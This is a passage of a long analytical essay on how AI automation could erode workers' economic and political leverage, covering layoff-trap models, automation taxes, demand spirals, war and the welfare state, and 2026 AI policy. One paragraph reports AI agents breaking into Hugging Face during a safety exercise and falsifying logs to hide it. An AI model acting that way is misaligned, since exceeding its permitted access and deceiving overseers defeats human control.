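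This seems too pessimistic about agreements that someone can enforce. The contract Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023 bound the studios as a group, and the writers could strike again if a studio ignored it. The model doesn't include an industry-wide union like this. But such a union would need members whose absence could still stop production, so it would have to act before AI could do most of their work.

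The policy that works in the model is a Pigouvian tax, a tax on each replaced worker equal to the loss that the replacement causes other firms. In the example, the tax is 36. A firm that replaced a worker would save 30, lose 4 in sales and pay 36 in tax, leaving it 10 worse off, which equals the ten firms' combined loss before tax. Any tax above 26 would stop the firm here, but a tax of 36 still allows worthwhile automation. If AI saved 45 instead of 30, the firms would gain 5 together, and a firm paying the tax would also gain 5 and go ahead.

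The government would have to know how much each firm had automated, which Falk and Tsoukalas think it could estimate from payrolls and purchase records. A harder problem is that their model has no foreign competitors. A country that introduced the tax alone might drive automated production abroad, so they suggest international coordination or a charge on imports, which brings back the problem of step 3.

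The current tax code provides another argument for such a tax, whether or not firms lose customers. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective US tax rate at 25.5 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on software and equipment. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no better or cheaper before tax. This would waste resources even if the worker immediately found another job.

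A basic income could still pay for everybody's food and rent even if it saved no jobs. Falk and Tsoukalas judge policies by whether they stop firms from automating too much, and they accept that a basic income would raise living standards. For someone with no wages, the size and reliability of the payment matter more than whether firms have automated the efficient number of tasks. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax That Gets Us There*, Santens (2026), who supports basic income, endorses the tax but rejects Falk and Tsoukalas's treatment of basic income.

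### Where the lost wages go

The model's conclusion depends on how much spending disappears when a worker loses a job. In the example, the 50 that used to pay a worker is split between the suppliers of AI, who get 20, and the firm's owners, who keep 30, and both groups spend money too. Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model so that owners spend part of their profits on the same firms' products. Replacing a worker saves the owners 30 but reduces sales by 40, so they couldn't make up for the lost sales even by spending everything they saved. If the lost sales were only 20, spending two-thirds of the savings would be enough.

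But the extension leaves out what the suppliers of AI do with their 20. Across a whole economy, every payment is somebody's income, so total spending falls only if the new recipients spend less than the workers did. This is quite likely at first, because people with high incomes save more. But their savings may pay for power stations and data centres, and building those creates sales for other firms. The model covers a single period and has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls, so it is more convincing about a sudden wave of layoffs than about the decades that follow.

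The ten firms produce and sell as much after the layoffs as before, but at lower prices, so people whose income does not come from wages can buy more, while dismissed workers with no income benefit little. Falk and Tsoukalas say that excess automation harms both workers and owners, which is true of their incomes in the model, but they leave these other customers out of the calculation. They acknowledge that counting money understates what people gain when better AI makes goods cheaper.

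Wages could fall too, which would make people worth employing again. In the example, firms would stop replacing workers once the wage had dropped from 50 to about 22, slightly above the cost of AI. Falk and Tsoukalas don't regard this as a solution, since workers would keep their jobs but lose more than half their pay. If AI became cheaper still, wages would have to fall further, as in the models of long-run wages.

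The price of AI also determines who keeps the savings. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* treats monopoly pricing of AI as one of two main influences on future tax revenue, along with whether displaced people find new work. If a monopolist charged 45 for AI that cost 20 to provide, a firm in the example would save only 5 by replacing a worker and lose 4 in sales, but it would still replace the worker to gain 1. Together, the ten firms would lose 35 for each worker replaced, while the AI company would make 25. Monopoly pricing could therefore leave employers worse off, with most of the benefit going to a company that had little reason to want them to stop replacing workers.

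### When weak sales cause more layoffs

In the AI Layoff Trap, a firm gains 26 from replacing a worker whether or not its rivals automate. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which layoffs reduce spending, weak sales squeeze profits, and firms respond by replacing more workers. New kinds of work slow this spiral by giving people other jobs, and falling prices could slow it by making wages go further.

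Chen's model has three possible outcomes. New work may appear quickly enough to make up for the jobs lost. If it does not, the labour share may fall and settle at a lower level, or it may collapse towards zero. The outcome depends mainly on how fast AI improves and how fast new work appears, although firms also need time to adopt new AI capabilities. In a scenario where AI capability grows by 20 per cent a year, US consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years, compared with a fall of 5 per cent in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

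Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different assumptions. In the median run, new work absorbed the people AI displaced. In about 14 per cent of runs, demand fell short by more than 30 per cent. That share depends on the range of assumptions Chen chose to test, so it is not the probability of a crash, and Chen calls the paper a stress test rather than a forecast.

Some of those assumptions make a crisis more likely. Owners in the model spend only 15 cents of each dollar they receive, while Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents. The short proof also has a sign problem. As printed, the equation implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes. The simulations still help show how a spiral might work, but they are weak evidence about how fast AI would have to improve to start one.

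Transfers do more good here than in Falk and Tsoukalas's model. When AI capability grows by 20 per cent a year, large transfers that begin within six months keep the labour share above 40 per cent, whereas without them it falls towards zero. The results differ because firms in the two models dismiss people for different reasons. Supporting a firm's customers can save jobs if the firm automates partly because its sales are falling, but it doesn't change the firm's decision if the only motive is to save money. Both cases could occur in a real economy, so a basic income might prevent layoffs in a slump but not in a boom.

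### Whether owners need human customers

If layoffs hurt owners as well as workers, owners have a selfish reason to accept a tax on automation or to pay for transfers. Together, they might accept costs that none of them could afford alone. This shared interest is the most reassuring part of Falk and Tsoukalas's account, but *The Intelligence Curse* argues that it would not last.

Drago and Laine expect companies to rely on ordinary customers for a while, and then to sell to one another, to states and to the people who own them. Café chains would close, but landlords and energy companies would earn more than ever. Owners might want to settle Mars or mine the oceans, and states would want territory and security. Meeting these demands would take land, energy, computers and robots, but would not depend on ordinary people having money to spend. In the extreme case, much of the economy could operate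 without human consumers.

Drago and Laine's comparison with oil states has a gap. An oil state doesn't need its own people as customers because it sells to foreigners, but the world as a whole has no foreigners to sell to. Somebody has to want what the machines produce. Drago and Laine answer that the owners will, and economically this is enough, because a factory owner needs customers with money but doesn't need any particular number of them.

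Owners could stop needing customers. Suppose they give a person 40 and the person spends all of it on their products. The owners get the 40 back, but making the products uses up perhaps 20 worth of energy, materials and machine time. This may still benefit the owners if the machines would otherwise have stood idle, as many do in a slump, because it keeps their businesses running. But if they could have used the same machines and energy for something they wanted themselves, they have given away 20.

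The need for customers would protect people mainly during the transition. A bakery cannot quickly switch to making rocket parts, and its owner would lose heavily if nobody could afford bread. The same is true of supermarkets, car makers and airlines. Lenders would also be exposed, because Americans owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages and, as Chen points out, falling prices wouldn't reduce the monthly payment. These businesses would have good reason to use their money and political influence to push for public support for people without incomes. Their influence would shrink as the economy shifted towards companies that sell to other companies.

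Spending is already very unequal. Chen estimates that the best-paid fifth of earners account for between 47 and 65 per cent of US consumer spending, with a central estimate of 59 per cent, which would leave about 41 per cent for the other four-fifths. Chen concludes that AI could cause a large fall in spending because it threatens many of the best-paid jobs. Sales would indeed suffer badly if well-paid office workers lost their salaries, but they would fall much less if people who were already poor became destitute.

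Some of the largest investments of 2026 also depend only indirectly on household spending. According to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, five large technology companies expect to invest more than $800 billion that year. It also reports that Anthropic's filing to go public implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on the pay of knowledge workers worldwide. The customers in that market would mostly be employers, who still depend on human consumers, directly or through the firms they sell to. But an AI company can grow for years by competing for the money employers now spend on wages.

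Governments also have a financial reason to want people in work. Taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, as RAND notes, and the best-paid tenth of earners pay 76 per cent of individual income tax. Losing many of those jobs would cut revenue just as more people needed help. The government could tax companies or AI instead, but it would then lose its financial reason to support people, as in step 4.

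Owners might also keep incomes up because they fear revolt. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that represents the owners of capital and can respond to angry workers by limiting automation, sharing its proceeds or repressing protest. Unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital, the state prefers repression, because this lets automation continue. More automation then makes further repression worthwhile. If the society in the model starts as a democracy, the growth of capital encourages owners to support a coup.

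This theoretical result describes a state that cares only about owners. It still undermines the hope that fear of a revolt would protect people's incomes when firms' need for customers had not, because a state can respond to that fear by spending money on police, whereas firms that need customers must leave people with money to spend.

### Jobs and AI in 2026

So far, no economy has come close to losing its customers. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), the US unemployment rate was around 4.1 per cent in September 2026, helped by growth in healthcare. This rules out mass unemployment, but not smaller or slower displacement. The rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and a programmer who now drives a taxi counts as employed. Growth in one industry can also hide losses in another.

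Companies blamed AI for more layoffs in 2026 than in 2025. Their explanations are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because a company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Critics call this "AI-washing". Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect, because a firm can use AI to avoid hiring instead of laying people off.

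Young people looking for a first job would feel this before anyone else. By some counts, postings for entry-level jobs have fallen by up to 73 per cent in four years, but those counts start from the hiring boom that followed the pandemic, and they measure postings rather than jobs. A convincing test would compare young workers in occupations that AI can do with young workers in other occupations, and with older workers in the same firms. Even then, a gap would show only that employers were hiring fewer beginners for certain jobs, and those beginners might have found work elsewhere. In a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, 52 per cent of top executives expected AI to increase entry-level hiring, but executives' expectations can change quickly, and Accenture sells advice on using AI.

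Chen's paper compares wages across 22 broad groups of occupations. Between 2019 and 2023, pay grew more slowly in the groups most exposed to AI, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. But pay in those groups had already been growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before tools such as ChatGPT existed. Once Chen allows for the earlier trend, the remaining effect is smaller and could easily be due to chance. Employment showed no clear relationship with exposure. With so few groups and data that end in 2023, the comparison could miss a moderate effect, and it doesn't cover the much more capable systems that came later.

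Accenture and Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimate that AI could automate or assist with 41 per cent of all work tasks. That figure includes tasks where AI would only help a worker, so it is not a forecast of job losses. Fuller says one reason AI has had so little visible effect is that only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed, partly because firms have poor data and don't train their staff. He expects wider use as cheaper and more specialised AI agents arrive. If he is right, many jobs have been safe so far because firms use AI badly, and competition will gradually remove that protection as some firms learn to use it well.

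The economist Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, thinks the current figures have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. He expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades but thinks most of those affected will find new work. In one scenario that he and two colleagues have studied, about 3 million Americans, or 2 per cent of the labour force, are out of work because of AI at any one time. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million US jobs in total from 2000 to 2007. In the AI scenario, many more than 3 million people would be unemployed at some point over the years, but the great majority of Americans would still be earning and spending.

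Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a more specific test of their theory, which is to see whether profits fall in an industry that has laid off large numbers of people because of AI. Lost customers would be a likely explanation for such a fall, because new technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, at least for a time. They recommend watching customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many competing firms are adopting similar tools. They accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for the effect to show. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret in a single industry, because call-centre staff buy very little from call centres, and most of the lost sales would be in other industries.

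## Mass armies, the welfare state and competition between states

Governments could keep people fed and housed even if no firm wanted workers, but an extension of step 3 holds that a state that supports people it doesn't need will fall behind a rival that abandons them. Between the early nineteenth century and 1945, rivalry seems instead to have led states in Europe and North America to do more for their people. Governments preparing for large wars needed millions of healthy men who could read an order and wouldn't desert, and in the same period ordinary people gained votes, free schools and pensions. If rivalry produced those gains because people were useful to the state, rivalry between states that fight and produce with machines could reverse them.

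### War and the growth of the state

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war shaped European government in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). A ruler who wanted to win wars needed soldiers, food and money, and had to take them from a reluctant population. This required officials, censuses and courts. Where people resisted, rulers often found bargaining easier than force, so they conceded parliaments, legal rights and eventually public services. Rulers who raised too little lost their territory to those who raised more. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

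Many early rulers hired their soldiers, often from abroad. In 1793 revolutionary France began drafting its own men on a huge scale, and its enemies gradually did the same. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studies 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. It attributes the rise of mass armies, and their later decline, mainly to changes in transport and communications. Railways, for example, made it possible to move and feed millions of men. A government that drafts its citizens, instead of just paying foreigners to fight, has to care whether those citizens are fit and what they think of the government.

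War also made governments depend on their people's money. Britain adopted its first income tax to fight revolutionary France, and the United States adopted one during the Civil War. *State Building in Historical Perspective* (Boix, 2014) explains why a ruler who lives on taxes might protect the people who pay them. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who stays to rule it gains more by taking part of each harvest and keeping other bandits out. The arrangement lasts only as long as a steady income is worth more to the ruler than one large theft. A ruler whose income came from machines would not have this reason to protect people.

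Rivalry between states did not always help ordinary people, even when rulers needed them. Russia fought in many of the same wars as France, but it had fewer rich towns to tax. Its rulers kept the peasants in serfdom and, from 1705, drafted them for life. This system produced an army that helped defeat Napoleon. Alexander II freed the serfs only in 1861, after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War.

Some scholars doubt that foreign rivals were the main reason rulers taxed so much. According to *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, leaders also have competitors at home, so they try to collect as much as they can whatever the threat from abroad. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, attributes the success of sovereign states partly to their common weights and measures, which helped them trade and therefore wage war. He also argues that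 sovereign rulers preferred to deal with one another, so a state could survive without being especially strong because its neighbours found it useful to recognise it.

### Taxes, votes, schools and pensions

The evidence that mass war helped ordinary people is strongest for taxes on the rich. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) compared 20 countries over two centuries. Countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top tax rates far more than countries that did not, while extending the vote had little effect on its own. The top US income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think voters found it fair to tax the rich heavily when poorer men had to risk their lives. This argument lost its force once governments stopped raising mass armies. The top US rate reached 94 per cent in 1944 and is now 37 per cent.

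The link with the vote is looser. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, about 40% of whom had not had it before, and to many women over 30. Swedish campaigners had demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". But Prussia drafted men from 1814 without giving them an equal vote, and Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. Military service gave people something to bargain with, but governments could still deny the vote to those they thought they could ignore.

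After Prussia defeated France in 1871, French politicians blamed their country's schools, and a decade later they made primary education free and compulsory. In *Education and Military Rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) studied data covering 150 years of European history and found that governments invested more in primary schooling when they faced military threats.

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan thinks governments often built schools for a different reason, to teach obedience. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America expanded after civil wars. After rebels nearly brought down Chile's government in 1859, it opened more schools in the rebel provinces, and her evidence suggests that it did so to teach obedience rather than as a concession. Kulveit and colleagues cite this study to support their claim that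 states built schools because they depended on their citizens. It does show a form of dependence, but these governments needed people's obedience more than their skills. That would make schooling less secure once AI could help keep order, because surveillance might cost less than teachers.

The evidence on welfare is also mixed. So many volunteers for the Boer War were unfit that British politicians worried about the health of the poor, and Parliament introduced school meals in 1906 and medical inspections of schoolchildren in 1907. But Bismarck introduced German health insurance in 1883 mainly to draw workers away from the socialists, and Sweden built one of the most generous welfare states after staying out of both world wars. *Mass Warfare and the Welfare State* (Obinger and Petersen, 2017) separates the effects of preparing for a war, fighting it and dealing with its results. Only the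 effects of preparation clearly depend on the need for healthy soldiers. After a war, governments may spend more simply because voters want to help millions of disabled men, widows and orphans.

People may keep government support after the original reason for it has gone, if they still have political power. American veterans of the Civil War are a hopeful example. According to Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), more than a quarter of federal spending between 1880 and 1910 went to pensions, mostly for former Union soldiers and their families. The army no longer needed these men, but they could vote, and politicians competed for their votes.

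Events after 1945 fit this explanation. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) compares how states with strong allies responded to military pressure. Democracies cut taxes at first, moved spending towards social programmes and raised taxes later. Autocracies immediately took as much as they could and failed to build a lasting tax system. Britain and the United States also ended conscription but kept their welfare states, so welfare does not depend only on a need for soldiers. However, both countries still needed workers and taxpayers, so their history can't show what governments would do when they no longer needed people for anything.

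### How a new technology can favour a harsher state

*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) generalises this kind of history into a model. "Anarchy" here means that no government has authority over states. *The Intelligence Curse* summarises the model in terms of how well people live under each form of society and how well that society competes. Technology determines which combinations of the two are possible. Competition eliminates the less competitive forms, and people can choose only among those that remain.

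Most new technologies help because they make kinder societies stronger, but a technology is dangerous if it makes some harsh form of society even stronger than the kinder ones. The table below uses invented scores and assumes that a state survives only if it is at least 90 per cent as strong as its strongest rival.

| Form of society | Welfare | Strength | Survives before AI | Survives after AI |
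|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated workers with votes | 6 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Forced labour | 2 | 7 | No | No |
| AI with generous public support | 9 | 13 | Not yet possible | No |
| AI with no public support | 1 | 15 | Not yet possible | Yes |

In the model, AI makes possible a society that is both more generous and stronger than any before it. But a state now needs a strength of 13.5 to survive, and only the society without public support reaches it, so the best welfare that people can choose falls from 6 to 1. If a state needed only 80 per cent of its strongest rival's strength, the generous society would survive too, and the best available welfare would rise to 9. Whether AI leaves people much worse or much better off therefore depends on how far a state can fall behind its strongest rival and still survive.

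MacInnes and colleagues use bronze and iron as examples. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons, and warriors in chariots dominated the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and inequality fell. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) makes a similar claim about horses, linking military technology that favours looters to the rise of monarchies. These examples are suggestive, but the evidence from distant periods is thin, and many other things changed at the same time. Rome relied on massed infantry, but it also had slavery on an enormous scale.

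Competition is also less likely to destroy states than it used to be. Conquerors have permanently eliminated very few states since 1945, and Costa Rica has managed without an army since 1948. But states may still copy a stronger rival long before it threatens to conquer them. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, using two centuries of data, that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. This supports the claim that rivalry speeds up AI adoption, but it doesn't show that rivalry makes governments stop supporting people.

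Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three things that could in principle stop competition from producing a world almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong coordination between states, or weapons that strongly favour the defender. In the table's terms, a defensive advantage lowers the strength a state needs to survive. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine are wary of relying on a single world power, because people would have no recourse if it became corrupt. They also expect AI to replace workers before it makes international coordination much easier. They argue that great wealth won't end rivalry either, though they accept that it might keep people alive and comfortable.

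### Taxes, soldiers and the threat of revolt

AI could weaken three of the ties that made European governments bargain with their people.

The first is taxation. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, spending on schools and hospitals would no longer pay for itself through higher income tax, and the government would need the cooperation of a few firms instead of millions of taxpayers. Those firms would gain some of the bargaining power that taxpayers lost.

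The second tie is the state's dependence on human soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the families its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. In February 1917, the Russian government ordered troops in Petrograd to fire on protesters. Some obeyed, but thousands then changed sides, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with automated forces would not face this risk, and even partial automation might remove it if a small, loyal force could then do the work of a large one.

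People can also threaten to revolt. AI could make revolt harder by helping the police identify organisers and predict protests. Arnet (2026) reports that Iran used face recognition, internet blackouts and AI to crush protests in which at least 7,000 people died. The account doesn't separate the effect of AI from ordinary violence, and Iran still relied on people to carry out the repression. Lane and Li describe how governments can acquire such tools without inventing them in *Economic Origins of Digital Dictatorship and Democracy*. In their model, the technology that helps monopolists extract more money from customers also helps states control their populations.

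*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because foreign opponents can use the technology too and a dictator can't frighten a disobedient AI system the way he could a general. The incidents of 2026 make this more plausible. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. A ruler who had replaced his army with such systems might lose control of them. But an unreliable army would not give people back their bargaining power, because unlike soldiers, the machines would have no families among them and no reason to take their side.

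*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) warns that AI could help a state become despotic, or could make it so much less capable than private organisations that people stop regarding it as legitimate. For someone without an income, a weakened state might be no better than a despotic one, since it would struggle to collect the taxes that pay for public support.

For now, armies still need many people. Russia and Ukraine have used vast numbers of drones since 2022, but each has also needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. People therefore keep some of the leverage that mass armies gave them, and could use it to win protections that are hard to remove later.

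### What public support costs in a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states care about their power relative to others because they can't count on help if they are attacked. It predicts that automated labour could become a basis of that power. A state that spent money supporting people who produce nothing could then fall behind a rival that spent it on more machines. How far it fell behind would depend on whether the cost of support grew with the economy.

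In the following illustration, two states each start with an output of 1 and grow in proportion to what they reinvest. One supports nobody and reinvests everything. The other supports its people, and it could do this by spending a fixed share of output or by buying them a fixed basket of goods:

No support: dY/dt = gY

Fixed share: dY/dt = g(Y − 0.2Y)

Fixed basket: dY/dt = g(Y − 0.2)

One state supports its people, while a rival that starts with the same output reinvests everything and grows at rate g. With a fixed share, people always receive 20 per cent of output. With a fixed basket, they always receive the same goods, which cost 20 per cent of initial output and never change in price. After time t, the ratio of the supporting state's output to its rival's is e^(−0.2gt) with the fixed share and 0.8 + 0.2e^(−gt) with the fixed basket.

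| Growth of the rival's output | Relative size with fixed share | Relative size with fixed basket | Basket's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 10-fold | 63% | 82% | 2.4% |
| 100-fold | 40% | 80% | 0.25% |
| 1,000-fold | 25% | 80% | 0.025% |

A state that always spends a fifth of its output shrinks without limit relative to its rival, whereas one that buys the fixed basket never falls below 80 per cent of the rival's size, because the basket soon costs almost nothing compared with output. It ends up about a third of a doubling time behind its rival, which would be about four months if output doubled every year.

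The comparison overstates the supporting state's disadvantage, since no real rival would reinvest everything. The rival's owners would consume some of its output, and its government might have to spend heavily on controlling the people it had abandoned. The supporting state could also begin its support later. If people still had wages until output grew tenfold, the basket would begin at 2 per cent of output and the state would end up only 2 per cent smaller than its rival.

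Even so, 80 per cent could be fatal in some circumstances. A lag of a few months would matter if the first state to build a certain weapon or AI system could immediately disarm the others. Size could also decide a war of attrition. In a simple model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, a force's fighting strength rises with the square of its size, so an army would destroy an equally good one 80 per cent as large and have 60 per cent of its own force left. But nuclear weapons or other strong defences can protect a much smaller state. The Soviet economy was probably never much more than half the size of the American one, yet the Soviet Union remained a military rival for four decades.

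The result also depends on the price of the basket. If the price grew at half the rate of the rival's output, the supporting state would end up at 60 per cent of the rival's size. If it grew at four-fifths the rate of the rival's output, the state would shrink without limit relative to the rival, as it does with the fixed share. If the price kept pace with the rival's output, support would take the state's entire output by the time the rival had grown about 55-fold.

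Food, heating and housing could become more expensive if AI competed with people for land and energy, since rents rise in step with output in the wage model with fixed land. These necessities would also cost more if the population grew, perhaps because people fled from states that didn't support them. Voters might reasonably demand new medicines and a share of the growth as well. Meeting these demands would reduce the state's power relative to other states, but it could keep people alive without meeting all of them.

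Restricting AI could cost a state more than the basket does. Bans that cut the growth rate by a fifth would have the same effect as spending a fifth of output for ever. A country with close rivals would therefore fall less far behind them if it allowed automation and paid people than if it protected their jobs. However, people who kept their jobs would keep some power to strike, so paying them instead would leave them more dependent on the government's goodwill.

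### Taxing companies that can leave

A government needs something to tax to pay for the basket. An AI company can serve customers from almost anywhere, so it may move its profits or its next data centre to a country with lower taxes. This gives each government a reason to undercut the others, even if all of them would raise more money by keeping their rates high. According to the OECD, the average corporate tax rate across the countries it tracks fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in 2023. Revenue from the tax did not fall as a share of GDP, so competition has limited the rates governments can set, but they can still tax companies.

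In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a global minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than this in one country, another country can collect the difference, so low rates attract less business. When calculating the tax, the group can exclude a small return on its payroll and physical assets, including data centres.

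The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies in this way. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed on the OECD's "side-by-side" system. It exempts groups with American parents from the rules that let one country collect tax on low-taxed profits in another, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Countries can still charge these groups 15 per cent on profits earned inside the country. The exemption covers most of the leading AI companies outside China, so it weakens the agreement for the companies that a government trying to replace lost wages would most need to tax. Still, the minimum tax shows that governments can limit tax competition while remaining rivals in other ways.

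Governments could also tax things that owners can't move abroad, such as land. In the wage model with 99 machines per person, landowners and energy owners receive 754, while all workers together earned 70 before the machines arrived. A tax of about 9 per cent on the owners' income would replace everyone's original pay. It would also raise more money as land became more expensive, which is when people would need more help with food and housing. Owners would have strong reasons to resist such a tax.

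### Rivalry and restraint in 2026

Competition between AI companies does not rule out every pause. In 2026, OpenAI was willing to lose some time to its competitors when its own systems had become a danger to it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It still began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, but announced a wider pause later that month. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set.

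Longer pauses are harder to promise. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what step 2 predicts, because Anthropic made its caution depend on how far behind its rivals were.

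In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could introduce without anyone else's agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down together.

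On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press describes it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord. A company that broke it might damage its reputation, but it would keep any lead it had gained.

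The United States and China also began to cooperate cautiously. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House referring to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government referred to an "AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new safeguards then because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

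Analysts whom VOA interviewed expected the channel to have a narrow purpose. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides less willing to hold back.

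Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally on both countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

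These agreements deal with accidents, cyberattacks and war. None limits how many workers companies can replace or commits a government to support those workers. The Shenzhen agreement comes closest to protecting one of the old sources of ordinary people's leverage over governments, because it keeps people in the chain of command. But it would allow a single officer to approve the actions of a thousand drones, and a government that needs one officer instead of a thousand soldiers has much less reason to bargain with its population.

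## Public support in three oil states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing what their people earn. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. A few thousand workers, many of them foreign, can pump the oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are clear examples of rentier states, and Norway is a partial one. All three are relevant to step 4, the claim that a state that no longer needs its people has less reason to support them.

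### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that AI would weaken every state's incentive to invest in its people, as oil has done in some states. A government that taxes wages earns something back when it builds a school, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Roads, courts and safety nets for people who start businesses pay off in a similar way. A government funded by oil gets no such return, so Drago and Laine expect it to invest just enough to extract the oil and get it to the ports. They expect governments funded by AI companies to behave the same way, and call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists see in mineral-rich countries where many people are poor.

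Drago and Laine's argument also undermines the common hope that a preference for human workers will protect some jobs. They accept that most parents will probably want a human teacher for their children however good AI becomes, but doubt that anyone will pay the teacher, since parents will have no wages and the state will have no use for educated workers.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, makes a similar comparison in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. A ruler who can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil and use the proceeds to pay security forces has little reason to educate the population or respect its rights. Kulveit and colleagues also cite rentier states as a sign that democracy weakens when governments stop relying on citizens for revenue.

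Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By their figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. These shares do not reliably show how well people live. Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources, yet Norway ranks second in the world for human development, while 73.5 per cent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

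Congo is also a weak example of the curse because decades of war have left its government with very little to spend on each person. Drago and Laine point to the country's $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but minerals in the ground bring in no revenue. A fairer test would compare two governments with similar amounts of money.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, income from natural resources averaged slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in both countries. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both came under decades of rule by one man: Sultan Qaboos in Oman, from 1970 until his death in 2020, and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea, since 1979.

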